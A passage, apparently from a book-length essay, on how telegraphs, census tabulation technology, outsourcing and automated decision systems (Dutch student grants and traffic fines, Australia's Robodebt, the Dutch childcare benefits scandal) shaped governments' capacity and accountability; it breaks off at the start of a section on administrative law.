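The telegraph's contribution is harder to establish. In their 2023 paper, Mastrorocco and Teso also counted how many cities in each county gained a telegraph connection to Washington between 1845 and 1852. The better-connected counties had more federal presence, more delegation and lower turnover. After 1852 every major town was on the network, so counties could no longer be compared this way. The published version uses only railway travel time.

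The broad trend is also a reason for caution about the telegraph's effect. The network was national by 1852, yet the share of counties with a federal presence was still about 15 per cent in 1859. A railway lets a supervisor send an inspector to open the cash box, while a telegraph usually just delivers the official's own account of its contents sooner. Faster reports help a government that trusts its reporters or can check them.

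Qing China is a useful comparison because the telegraph spread there while railways were still scarce. *Telegraph, Media, and State Information Capacity* (2025) uses the telegraph's arrival in the late nineteenth century to measure how much it helped the state learn of local natural disasters and provide famine relief. The government built the lines mostly for military purposes, which helps the comparison because it was less likely to have chosen their routes with famine in mind.

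The telegraph could improve relief only if local officials reported disasters honestly and the government could respond, and neither was certain. An official with reason to hide a flood can leave it out of a telegram as easily as out of a letter. High-ranking local officials wrote to the emperor in confidential reports called memorials and had a duty to report disasters at once. Miao, Noe and Yan (2024) study whether they instead formed alliances to withhold the news.

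Even an honest report might achieve little, because a telegraph could not refill granaries. A drought in northern China led to a terrible famine between 1876 and 1879, before the country had a telegraph network. *North China famine, 1876-79* attributes the state's lack of preparation to rebellions, foreign aggression, shortage of money, the decline of the public granaries and weak leadership at the top.

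The clearest benefits of the Chinese telegraph came through markets. *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices* compares changes in grain prices between places that gained the telegraph and places that had not. Access reduced the size and frequency of extreme prices. Prices responded less to bad local weather and more to bad weather in other connected regions, as one would expect if merchants were sending grain wherever prices were highest. The Economic History Society's *Wiring China* also reports that the telegraph lowered prices in areas hit by flood or drought, especially where long-distance traders had their home base or a clubhouse. The telegraph may therefore have helped people in famine districts eat better without making the state more capable.

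The lines also served users outside the court. *The Wire* (Thompson, 2015) describes a mixed system in which a privately owned telegraph network worked alongside the government's express couriers. The telegraph made it easier for provincial governors to communicate with one another as well as with the throne. Quicker reports may help a ruler supervise powerful governors, but the ruler may lose out if those governors can agree on a common position.

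### What the wires did for voters

In the United States, both the public and the government used the telegraph. The inventor Samuel Morse thought only the government should own it, but Congress refused to pay to extend his first line, between Washington and Baltimore, and private investors bought the line in 1846. Newspapers were among the telegraph companies' biggest customers.

In *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation*, Wang (2025) studied whether faster news brought more people to the polls. Only daily papers in the larger towns could afford telegraphed news, and small weeklies copied it from them, so Wang measured each county's distance to the nearest daily paper with a telegraph connection to Washington. Before the telegraph, Wang used the distance to Washington itself. Fayette, Missouri, had no telegraph line in this period, but when the network reached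 St. Louis, 120 miles away, Washington news appeared in Fayette's weekly paper ten days sooner.

Such gains came mostly from lines that companies built to distant cities, so they are unlikely to reflect anything else happening in Fayette. Wang compared changes in turnout between 1840 and 1852 across counties in the same state. A county that came 260 miles closer to telegraphed news saw turnout in presidential elections rise by about 3.2 percentage points, or 4.5 per cent of the average. Turnout in House elections at first showed no clear effect, but it showed a similar one once Wang excluded places where a party ran a candidate for president but none for the House.

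The effect seems to have come through newspapers. It was larger in counties that had a newspaper in 1840, while having a magazine that carried no news made no difference. Wang also counted words in 102 small-town weeklies. For every 100 miles closer a paper was to telegraphed news, it mentioned Congress about 5 per cent more often, slavery about 10 per cent more often, and its own town about 4 per cent less often.

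This effect also depended on an older law. Since 1792, editors had been able to mail each other their newspapers for free, so a weekly paper in Missouri could copy news that a St. Louis daily had paid for. Without the law, telegraphed news would have spread more slowly beyond the cities.

Faster news brought more people to the polls between 1840 and 1852, but it does not appear to have given voters closer control of the government. Wang found that it had little effect on the parties' shares of the vote, and none on how members of Congress voted or how many bills they introduced.

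## What happens to an agency that stops building its own machines?

Railways and telegraphs brought information to Washington faster, but clerks still had to turn it into something officials could use. The US census is a good case to study because the Census Bureau built much of its own data-processing machinery for most of the twentieth century and then stopped. *Census Technology, Politics, and Institutional Change, 1790-2020* (Ruggles and Magnuson, 2020) traces how the census turned households' answers into published tables, and argues that outsourcing this work in the 1990s led to soaring costs and two near-disasters. The near-disasters are well documented, but the argument about cost is weaker.

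### More forms than clerks could count

Until 1840, census takers did the counting themselves. Each line of the form covered a household and each column a kind of person, so a census taker only had to add up his columns and send in the totals. By 1840 the form had eighty columns, most of them three-eighths of an inch wide, and census takers often wrote in the wrong one. In northern towns with few or no black residents, a few white people entered in the wrong column could make much of the black population appear insane. The published figures classed one in fourteen black people in Maine as insane or "idiotic", against one in 4,310 in Louisiana, and Secretary of State John C. Calhoun cited them as evidence that freedom harmed black people. The physician Edward Jarvis exposed the error when he noticed that many towns reporting insane black residents had also reported no black residents.

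For the 1850 census, reformers gave each person a separate line and had the forms sent to Washington for counting. The new form had far fewer columns, but Washington now had 23 million lines to tabulate for the free population alone, compared with 3.1 million in 1840. Clerks made tally marks on large sheets and added them up. They handled each of 700,000 forms at least seven times and had to start again from the forms for every table. The staff grew from 170 for the 1850 census to 1,495 clerks for the 1880 census. William Merriam, a later census director, remarked that the office would soon be unable to finish tabulating one census before the next began.

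### Holes, pins and mercury

In 1889 Robert Porter, who ran the census, held a contest to find a better way to count the results. All three entrants proposed that clerks copy each person's details once onto a separate piece of card or paper, which the office could then sort and count as often as it liked. After sorting the pieces by sex, for example, clerks could count the ages in each pile without going back to the forms. Charles Pidgin used coloured cardboard chips, William Hunt used paper slips marked in coloured inks, and Herman Hollerith, who had worked on the 1880 census, used cards with punched holes.

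Each contestant had to copy the 1880 records of 10,491 St. Louis residents and produce a set of tables from them. Hollerith's cards were the quickest to prepare. They were also eight times as fast to count as the chips and ten times as fast as the slips, because a machine counted them.

A Hollerith card had room for 288 holes, and each position had a meaning, such as "female" or "native-born". The operator put a card in a press and pulled a handle, which lowered 288 spring-loaded pins onto it. Solid card pushed a pin back, but a pin over a hole went through into a small cup of mercury and completed an electrical circuit, which moved a dial forward by one. The operator could also set a dial to move only for a combination of holes, such as white, female and native-born, and could count up to forty items in one pass. The current also opened the lid of one of 24 boxes, so the operator could sort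 the cards for the next count while doing this one.

Each clerk could process 7,000 to 8,000 cards a day. The Census Office estimated that the machines would save $580,000 in wages on the 1890 census, and it paid Hollerith $230,390 to rent 56 of them for four years. For 1900 it rented 311 machines, along with sorters and punches, for $428,239.

### The machine shop

The government now depended on a single supplier. The Census Office became a permanent agency in 1902, and its next director, Simon North, thought the rents Hollerith charged for his machines were exorbitant. Hollerith's original patents were due to expire in 1906. North obtained $40,000 from Congress, less than a tenth of the rental bill for 1900, and used it to open a machine shop in 1907. He hired four of Hollerith's disaffected engineers and let his staff patent their inventions privately, provided the government could use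 them for free. Hollerith lobbied President Roosevelt without success. He got North dismissed under President Taft, then unsuccessfully sued North's successor, Edward Durand.

Durand wanted to keep the shop's mechanics employed between censuses. In 1912 he warned that if they left, it would be "almost impossible to secure competent men" to replace them.

The shop never made all of the Bureau's machines. The Bureau rented extra ones and relied on a private company to build UNIVAC, the first commercial computer, which arrived in 1951. But its staff knew the work well enough to decide what a machine had to do, test it and alter it. After extensive tests, they concluded that UNIVAC could halve the cost of processing data. Companies wanted their knowledge too. IBM, which had grown out of Hollerith's company, hired the Bureau's chief of machine tabulation in the late 1940s and soon brought out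 a machine that included the Bureau's improvements. The Bureau leased 32 of them for the 1950 census.

By then the slowest step was punching the cards, which took nearly 2,000 operators more than fourteen months in 1950. The Census Bureau's engineers worked with the National Bureau of Standards, another government agency, to develop a scanner called FOSDIC that read the answers straight from the forms. People marked their answers by filling in circles, and the Census Bureau photographed the forms onto microfilm, where the filled-in circles were transparent on the negative. The scanner used Hollerith's method with light instead of pins. It shone a beam at each position in turn, and wherever the light got through, a photoelectric cell recorded the answer on magnetic tape.

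For the 1990 census, the Bureau built 21 of these scanners, each 22 times as fast as those it used in 1960. They read a billion pages in 100 days, nearly half a million per machine per day. The Bureau's engineering was outstanding, though its competence did not always serve the people it counted. Census officials helped plan the internment of Japanese Americans in the 1940s.

### Closing the shop

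President Clinton took office in 1993 promising to shrink the federal government, and his administration pressed agencies to hand work to private firms. That year, a hiring freeze and budget cuts made it hard for the Bureau to hire experts who could judge whether a firm could take over its data capture (the conversion of completed forms into digital records), so it outsourced that assessment. Based on the resulting study, senior official John Thompson recommended a new digital imaging system in February 1996. The Bureau invited bids in August and closed the machine shop's successor the same year. According to Ruggles and Magnuson, even the optimistic analysis behind the decision projected no significant savings.

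Few of the Bureau's leaders seem to have seen outsourcing as a turning point. When the Bureau's historian later asked leaders who had served between 1989 and 1998 to name the most important developments of their time, none mentioned it.

The main contracts for the 2000 census went to two aerospace companies, Lockheed Martin for the scanning system and TRW for the centres that would run it. It took about 35 of the new scanners to do the work of one FOSDIC, so when the Bureau replaced its 21 FOSDICs with 162 scanners, throughput fell by about 75 per cent. During the 1998 rehearsal, staff had to stop the system every fifteen minutes to clean dust off the lenses. Testing eventually showed that the system could not process every answer by the legal deadline of 31 December 2000. The Bureau and its contractors hastily rearranged the work to capture first only what Congress needed to divide up its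 seats, and left questions such as income and education for a second pass.

The Lockheed Martin contract rose from $49 million to $220 million, and TRW's from $188 million to $314 million. The contractors had not consulted the staff experienced in processing millions of forms, and the Bureau had little experience of managing contractors. It documented its requirements poorly and kept changing them. Each change cost money, and because the contracts were "cost-plus" rather than fixed-price, the Bureau paid the extra expenses instead of the contractors. The Bureau's own specialists complained that they could not understand the system because its documentation was full of technical jargon. That must have made it hard for them to tell whether a change was necessary or fairly priced.

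The Bureau counts people and does not regulate anyone, but outsourcing had left it without enough expertise of its own, much like a boiler inspector who cannot read the manufacturer's logs.

The 2010 census went worse. Lockheed Martin won a $500 million contract that included an online form, then announced in 2006 that it could not have the form ready for a large-scale test. The Bureau's director cancelled online responses, citing the risk of cyberattacks as well. Harris, another defence contractor, won $600 million to supply handheld computers for the staff who visit households that do not reply. The software did not work properly, and the projected cost more than doubled. In 2008 the Bureau went back to paper for those visits. According to Ruggles and Magnuson, this added as much as $3 billion to the cost of the census. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies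 for Congress, had already issued nine warnings about the management of the contractors.

### How much of the cost was the contractors' doing?

Ruggles and Magnuson point out that the cost of the census per household rose by 79 per cent in 2000, after inflation. Data capture can explain only a small part of that. GAO's *2000 Census* (2001) put the rise at $24, from $32 per housing unit to $56. Of that, $16 came from collecting data in the field and $3 from technology. The two data-capture contracts eventually cost $534 million, or less than $5 for each of the country's 116 million housing units. Even if the contracts had cost nothing, the cost per housing unit would have risen by about 60 per cent.

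The National Academies' *Planning the 2020 Census*, a review by a panel of experts, largely attributes the increase to a political dispute. The administration wanted to use statistical sampling to account for some of the people who did not reply, and the majority in Congress opposed it. The Bureau therefore had to plan two censuses until the Supreme Court ruled out sampling for dividing up House seats in January 1999, little more than a year before the count.

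Costs had also risen steeply while the Bureau still built its own scanners. In 2009 dollars, the cost per housing unit was $17 in 1970, $33 in 1980 and $43 in 1990. Between 1970 and 1980, the Bureau more than doubled its door-to-door staff, partly to find people whom earlier censuses had missed. In the 1980s fewer households mailed back their forms, so the Bureau had to make more visits. Ruggles and Magnuson acknowledge this rise, which critics at the time used as an argument for outsourcing.

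The 75 per cent fall in throughput is not a like-for-like comparison either. FOSDIC read filled-in circles, while the new system was also supposed to read handwriting, which is harder. It read handwriting badly, and staff had to type in many of the answers. Ruggles and Magnuson also repeat an estimate that scanning the 2010 forms cost about fifteen times as much as typing them in by hand. They appear to have taken it from a eulogy for FOSDIC's inventor, which is not a neutral source.

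The 2000 census was also more accurate in some ways than the 1990 census. The National Academies panel reports that the estimated net undercount of Hispanic residents fell from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The national total was almost exactly right, but only because large numbers of duplicates offset similar numbers of missed people. The contractors deserve little credit for this, since scanning forms doesn't help reach households that never received one, but outsourcing data capture did not ruin the count.

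The failures of 2010 are better evidence against the contractors. Brazil conducted its 2010 census entirely with handheld computers, using a much longer questionnaire, and bought 190,000 devices for less than $20 million. Harris's contract also covered control systems and office equipment, so the prices are not directly comparable. Canada introduced an online form in 2006, and the share of people using it rose from 18 per cent that year to 54 per cent in 2011. The cost of its census per dwelling rose only from 38.85 Canadian dollars in 1996 to 40.32 in 2006, at 2008 prices.

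The technology evidently worked, so the American failures were avoidable. But Ruggles and Magnuson do not identify who built the Brazilian and Canadian systems, so the comparison cannot show that outsourcing explains the difference. The National Academies panel offers another explanation for Canada's steady costs: its planners assume a fixed budget, adjusted for population growth, and design the census to fit it.

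### What happened in 2020

Ruggles and Magnuson expected the cost of the 2020 census to rise significantly, though perhaps by less than in 2000 or 2010. They thought the census might substantially undercount immigrants, and they worried most that the technology would fail. They also thought the Bureau had too few skilled employees left to take the work back.

In 2016 the Bureau again had to choose between building and buying, this time for its online form and the mobile apps for door-to-door staff. According to *2020 U.S. census plagued by hacking threats, cost* (Brown, 2019, Reuters), about half a dozen of the Bureau's own coders had already built a prototype online form, Primus, which had performed well in smaller surveys. The Bureau instead chose a company called Pegasystems, expecting its system to cost $84.5 million, compared with $127 million to build one in-house. John Thompson, then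 the director, had recommended the imaging system in 1996. He described the 2016 decision as a "tough call" because he believed Primus could handle a full census but was less sure of the in-house mobile apps. By January 2018, the estimate for Pegasystems had risen to $167.3 million.

On 7 February 2020, a month before the online form was due to open, the Bureau replaced Pegasystems' version with Primus. Reuters' *Census says switching software for U.S. population count* reported that the contractor's system had trouble scaling to the target of 600,000 users. Pegasystems insisted that its software could handle the full volume.

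Primus had no downtime, according to GAO's *2020 Census* (2021). By mid-August, 63.4 per cent of households had responded without a visit, against a target of 60.5 per cent. The door-to-door staff used smartphones and completed more cases per hour than the Bureau had planned.

The 2020 census relied heavily on contractors without another disaster, and it also cost less than expected. GAO's *2020 Census* (2023) put the total at about $13.7 billion, including $1.1 billion for the pandemic response, compared with a 2017 estimate of $15.6 billion. In constant dollars, that was $99 per household, about 7 per cent more than in 2010. Nearly 44 per cent of the spending went on contractual services, a category that also includes postage and training.

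Primus probably explains part of the difference. The Bureau had an alternative to its contractor in 2020, as it did in 1907 but not in 2000, and the alternative was cheap to keep. If six coders cost $150,000 a year each, five years of their work would come to $4.5 million, less than 3 per cent of the Pegasystems estimate, although that contract covered more than the online form and preparing Primus for the whole country must have cost extra. Ruggles and Magnuson underestimated how much a few remaining experts could do.

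They were right to worry about an undercount, but outsourcing may not have caused it. The Census Bureau's *Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* puts the net undercount of Hispanic residents, a rough stand-in for immigrants, at 4.99 per cent, up from 1.54 per cent in 2010. That is about the same as in 1990, when the Bureau still used its own scanners. The pandemic and the Trump administration's attempt to add a citizenship question are more likely causes than the contractors.

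The Bureau still struggles to build large systems. GAO's *Information Technology* (2026) reports that a programme to replace the separate systems for each survey with shared ones ended in March 2020 without doing so. Four new programmes are under way for the 2030 census and other surveys. GAO examined the one for storing and processing data and judged its cost estimate reliable but its schedule unreliable.

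### Seven countries

One agency's history can't show whether relying on contractors generally makes governments worse at using computers. Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues (2008), in *Digital Era Governance*, compared government computing in Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. They found that the more power IT companies had, the worse government systems performed.

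*Government IT Performance and the Power of the IT Industry*, the project's 2004 conference paper, describes measures of the companies' power that included how governments contracted with them and how far the largest firms dominated the market and the technology. The measures of how well government systems performed included the share of projects that governments eventually scrapped. The scores covered 1990 to 2003, according to Prospect's *Public sector IT failures*.

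The Netherlands did best and Britain worst. In a review in LSE's *Journal Reviews of Digital Era Governance*, Craig Berry argues that Britain did badly because very few firms won government contracts and management reforms had weakened the government's own capacity. Governments that did well kept their own technical staff and made firms compete.

Seven countries provide only limited evidence for such a claim. Suppose the three with powerful IT industries also had the three worst systems. There are 35 ways to choose three countries from seven, so chance alone would produce a perfect match about 3 per cent of the time. Such a match would be fairly strong evidence if the two sets of scores were independent, but the same team judged both using qualitative criteria. A researcher who knows that a country's projects have failed may be more likely to judge its contractors too powerful.

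The direction of causation is also uncertain. Companies may become powerful because a government is already bad at running its own systems and hands them the work. In the case of the census, though, the order of events is clear. The Bureau's scanners set a record in 1990, before it stopped building them, so poor performance at data capture cannot have been why it turned to contractors.

The national scores also hide differences within countries. The United States ranked among the better performers in a period that included the troubled 2000 census. The study covered only a few services, including tax and immigration, and left out health, social care and defence, where some of the largest projects are.

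Dunleavy and colleagues argue that officials need both their own expertise and a market in which suppliers compete. They don't go as far as saying that governments should build everything themselves. The Census Office of 1900 had capable staff but only one serious supplier. By 2000 the Bureau could invite bids from several companies, but it had lost much of the expertise it needed to manage the winners.

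The effort and expense of keeping such expertise give agencies an ordinary reason to let it go. *The Advent of a 'Digital State' and Government-business Relations* (Bastow, Dunleavy and colleagues, 2000), an early paper from the same group, quotes the sociologist James Coleman's point that people may give up control to avoid the effort of staying knowledgeable. *The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024), a later paper by two of the group, applies the argument to Silicon Valley firms and AI. An agency has to pay its experts every year, but, like the Bureau in February 2020, it may not discover how much it needs them until a contractor fails.

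## Who holds the power to decide when rules become software?

Agencies that award benefits or collect fines use computers to decide individual cases, but someone must first turn the law into instructions for a machine. A statute may require parents to contribute what they can afford to a student's costs, but a program needs a formula to calculate that amount. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that the people who write such formulas have acquired the discretion that officials used to exercise case by case.

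They studied large Dutch agencies that handle thousands of similar cases and described three stages in the agencies' history. In a street-level bureaucracy, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, officials deal with applicants directly and have plenty of room to use their own judgment. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials fill in templates on a computer, which proposes or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles an ordinary case, and the system designers matter most.

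### Students who could sew

The State Student Grants Department used to choose gifted but poor students to support. The group changed little from year to year, so most officials knew their students, and sometimes telephoned them or asked a dean about their progress. If a student's father was a small shopkeeper without proper accounts, officials estimated the father's income. They also gave some girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Almost the only check on these officials was that a superior had to sign their decisions.

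From the mid-1960s the department used computers to store records and print decisions. Automating each step meant standardising the one before. To print letters from templates, the department had to sort its decisions into categories. Once it had the categories, it knew which facts it needed about each applicant and could collect them on a standard form. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal.

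The Student Finance Act of 1986 set detailed rules for assessing applications, and the new agency that took over had no street-level officials outside its appeals department. Clerks typed in the students' forms, and the computer calculated and printed the awards. A person considered an application only if the student objected. Ten years later the students were complaining about the service, and the clerks about work that resembled a conveyor belt. The agency reorganised again, and this time the clerks began to disappear too, because applicants could enter their own details and the system could fetch income data from the tax authorities.

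Scott described states that changed the way people held property to fit their maps. The Dutch legislature did something similar when it wrote a grants law that a computer could apply, though it would probably have moved towards detailed rules anyway because the number of applicants was growing.

### Fifteen kilometres an hour over the limit

Until 1990, a Dutch driver caught speeding might deal with three officials who could let him off. The police officer could give him a warning. If he got a ticket and did not pay, a public prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and after that a judge decided. Drivers who still refused to pay usually went unpunished.

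In 1990 the government moved most traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a computer system to handle them. A camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computers send out the fine. Anyone caught driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast pays a fixed amount, whatever the reason. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this. Someone reviews a case only if the driver appeals, and few drivers do. At first the agency left its telephone number off the fines because it thought drivers should not be able to contact it.

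### Where the discretion went

Bovens and Zouridis accept that a system-level agency leaves hardly any discretion in individual cases. They argue that discretion over how a rule applies to everybody passes to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who choose the definitions and settle what vague terms mean. The checks developed for street-level officials fit these people badly, because a superior signs one decision at a time, a court reviews a decision about one person, and parliament votes on the statute without seeing the program. Bovens and Zouridis therefore see the problem as mainly one of political control, since writing the program is closer to drafting rules than to applying them.

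Courts can overrule designers. When the student grants agency built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into its software, the administrative court rejected that reading. But a court can do this only after somebody appeals, and most people who receive a computer-printed letter do not know that it rests on an interpretation of the rules.

The claim also slightly oversimplifies where discretion ends up. Other researchers found that Dutch officials in automated agencies kept some freedom of interpretation, though it had become hidden. An official who cannot change a formula can still choose how to describe an applicant when entering the facts. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, acknowledge this for complicated areas of law. They add that designers have no formal authority, because a manager or minister must still approve the designers' proposals. This is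 the principal-agent problem again, since a minister who cannot read the program has to rely on the designers' account of it.

Their chapter also reports that in 2014 computers made 77 per cent of the decisions on child benefit, which had just under 2 million claimants, and settled about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people submitted each year. The tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to decide who qualifies for means-tested help, usually without checking it. A mistake can therefore spread from one agency to another, and it is hard to undo. In the systems the researchers studied, staff could not delete a decision after withdrawing it and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

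The agencies' own IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of these old programs either, because their predecessors had been adding to them for years. Such an agency has partly lost the power to decide, even though no outsider has taken it. Meanwhile, two newer groups had gained influence. Small teams of developers now continually proposed changes to the systems, and data analysts looked for patterns showing whose file deserved a closer look. Zouridis and colleagues concluded that most discretion would soon be "digital discretion". They also admitted that nobody had systematically explored whether democratic checks on developers had improved since 2002.

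### Twenty-six equal fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover social security payments from people who had under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

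Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to owe A$450 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, though she owed nothing.

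Averaging income over the year gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work. The department invited people to prove the inference wrong, and demanded the money if they could not. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from an employer she had left years earlier.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a Royal Commission (Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry), estimated that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. The department pursued roughly 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. Some fell deep into debt or went without food, and some died by suicide.

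### Why the warnings did not stop it

Government lawyers saw the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, received internal advice that averaging might be unlawful. A former director there later called the advice "as definitive as I've ever seen", according to SBS. A Social Services lawyer found no evidence that the department had shared the advice with Human Services, the department developing the scheme. Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015, but never asked directly whether averaging was lawful.

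Ministers approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a document that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the proposal.

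The best chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017. After heavy public criticism, Human Services paused it and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that in January an in-house lawyer told a senior colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to consult the Australian Government Solicitor. The Ombudsman instead received new internal advice, which the Royal Commission found was incorrect and written under pressure. Officials also gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice and falsely said it concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this too was corrupt conduct. It cleared the four other people the Royal Commission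 had referred to it, and did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, the department began about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 930,000 later. An Ombudsman with accurate information might have prevented the later reviews, which were about four-fifths of the total.

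Later warnings were no more effective. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals. Each ruling, however, helped only one person. Lawyers in both departments often left advice in draft and did not make sure senior officials saw it. Lawyers Weekly reported that advice from the outside firm Clayton Utz never reached the head of Social Services, who said she learned of it only in November 2019.

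The scheme ended soon after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. That November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero.

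Robodebt supports only part of what Bovens and Zouridis claimed. The decision that mattered did move from the officials who handled cases to a few people who designed the process, but these were managers and policy officials. The fault lay in dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and people could see the problem without reading any code. Courts and ministers could have judged the method, but officials prevented them by hiding the method or the advice about it.

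The Federal Court approved a second settlement for Robodebt victims only on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) describes it as the country's biggest. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of an earlier A$112 million. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says that victims should receive the money before the end of 2026, and that parliament passed a law in September to exempt it from tax and income tests. The class action's funder has gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

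### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software selected people for investigation, and officials and judges then applied an all-or-nothing rule. The tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims afterwards. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and had to pay €1,500 herself, but could prove only €1,200 of it, would have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the statute did let the authority take the circumstances into account, a discretion that officials and judges had not been using.

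After a fraud case in 2013 alarmed politicians, the Dutch tax authority looked harder for people cheating on childcare benefit. Officials treated some parents as suspects because they used the same childminding agency. The authority also used a program that scored applications for risk and sent the highest scores to staff for checking. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the program scored applicants partly on whether they were Dutch nationals, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Two parents missing the same receipt could fare very differently if an official examined only one of their files. Data analysts' discretion over which files get checked can matter as much as discretion over the decision itself.

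*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the scandal, found that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, also found in 2024 that all three branches of the state had failed. Legislators and judges had let the harsh rule stand for years although they could read it, so better access to the software would have exposed the discrimination but probably not the all-or-nothing repayments.

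The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and more to those with greater losses. By mid-2026 it had completed nearly all the basic assessments, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). It aims to make an offer to everyone entitled to additional compensation by the end of 2027. That target is in doubt because the foundation that most parents choose to assess their losses completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

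The redress has produced its own errors. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, that real victims waited longer as a result, and that the ministry will not ask for the money back. The government had promised to reassess every case in which the authorities took a victim's children into care, but in September EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the government would not do so for now. The state's liability may also grow. According to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti,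 2026), a court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

### What software does better than a clerk

Neither scandal justifies returning to a system in which an official could cut girls' grants because they could sew. Software gives the same answer to two applicants with the same facts, regardless of who arrives by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the system covered only part of the problem and officials relied on it too heavily. Zouridis and colleagues worry about automation more than most, but they still judge that it has made these agencies fairer and faster in many respects.

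Uniformity also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 2,000 of 100,000 applicants, for many different reasons. Each applicant has to appeal separately, and one successful appeal proves little about the others. If a program wrongly refuses 2,000 people because of one bad definition, a single ruling can settle all their cases, and the agency can search its records for everybody affected. Australia could cancel the Robodebt debts together in 2020 because they all relied on the same faulty method. The Dutch government had to decide family by family who had been treated unjustly, which may partly explain why its redress has been so slow and has gone to so many of the wrong people.

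An auditor can also submit a thousand invented applications to a program, resubmit them with only the nationality changed, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a clerk. This works even if nobody can extract the rules from the code, as in the old Dutch systems, as long as she can run the program.

But someone must have both the right to inspect these systems and a reason to do so. Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002 that agencies publish their decision trees, that parliament review the digital version of new rules, and that a separate authority might supervise such systems. They also proposed hardship clauses, so that people could raise circumstances the program ignored. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts, and that Australia consider giving a body the power to monitor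 and audit automated decisions. The government accepted both recommendations, at least in principle. The Commission also recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. This may be the more important reform, because in 2017 the Ombudsman already had the power to investigate and still reached the wrong conclusion.

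## How have courts and legislatures kept watch over expert agencies?

The Australian Ombudsman had the power to investigate Robodebt in 2017, but depended on officials for the legal advice that would have settled the matter. Judges and legislators are often in the same position when they try to check an agency that knows more than they do. Caputo reads the history of American administrative law, the rules on how agencies decide things and how courts review them, as a series of attempts to cope with this difficulty. He calls it the "capability-accountability trap", and it works roughly like this:

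1. A new technology creates problems that legislators and judges cannot handle.
2. The government sets up an agency of experts and lets them decide.
3. Outsiders cannot tell whether the experts' decisions are right.
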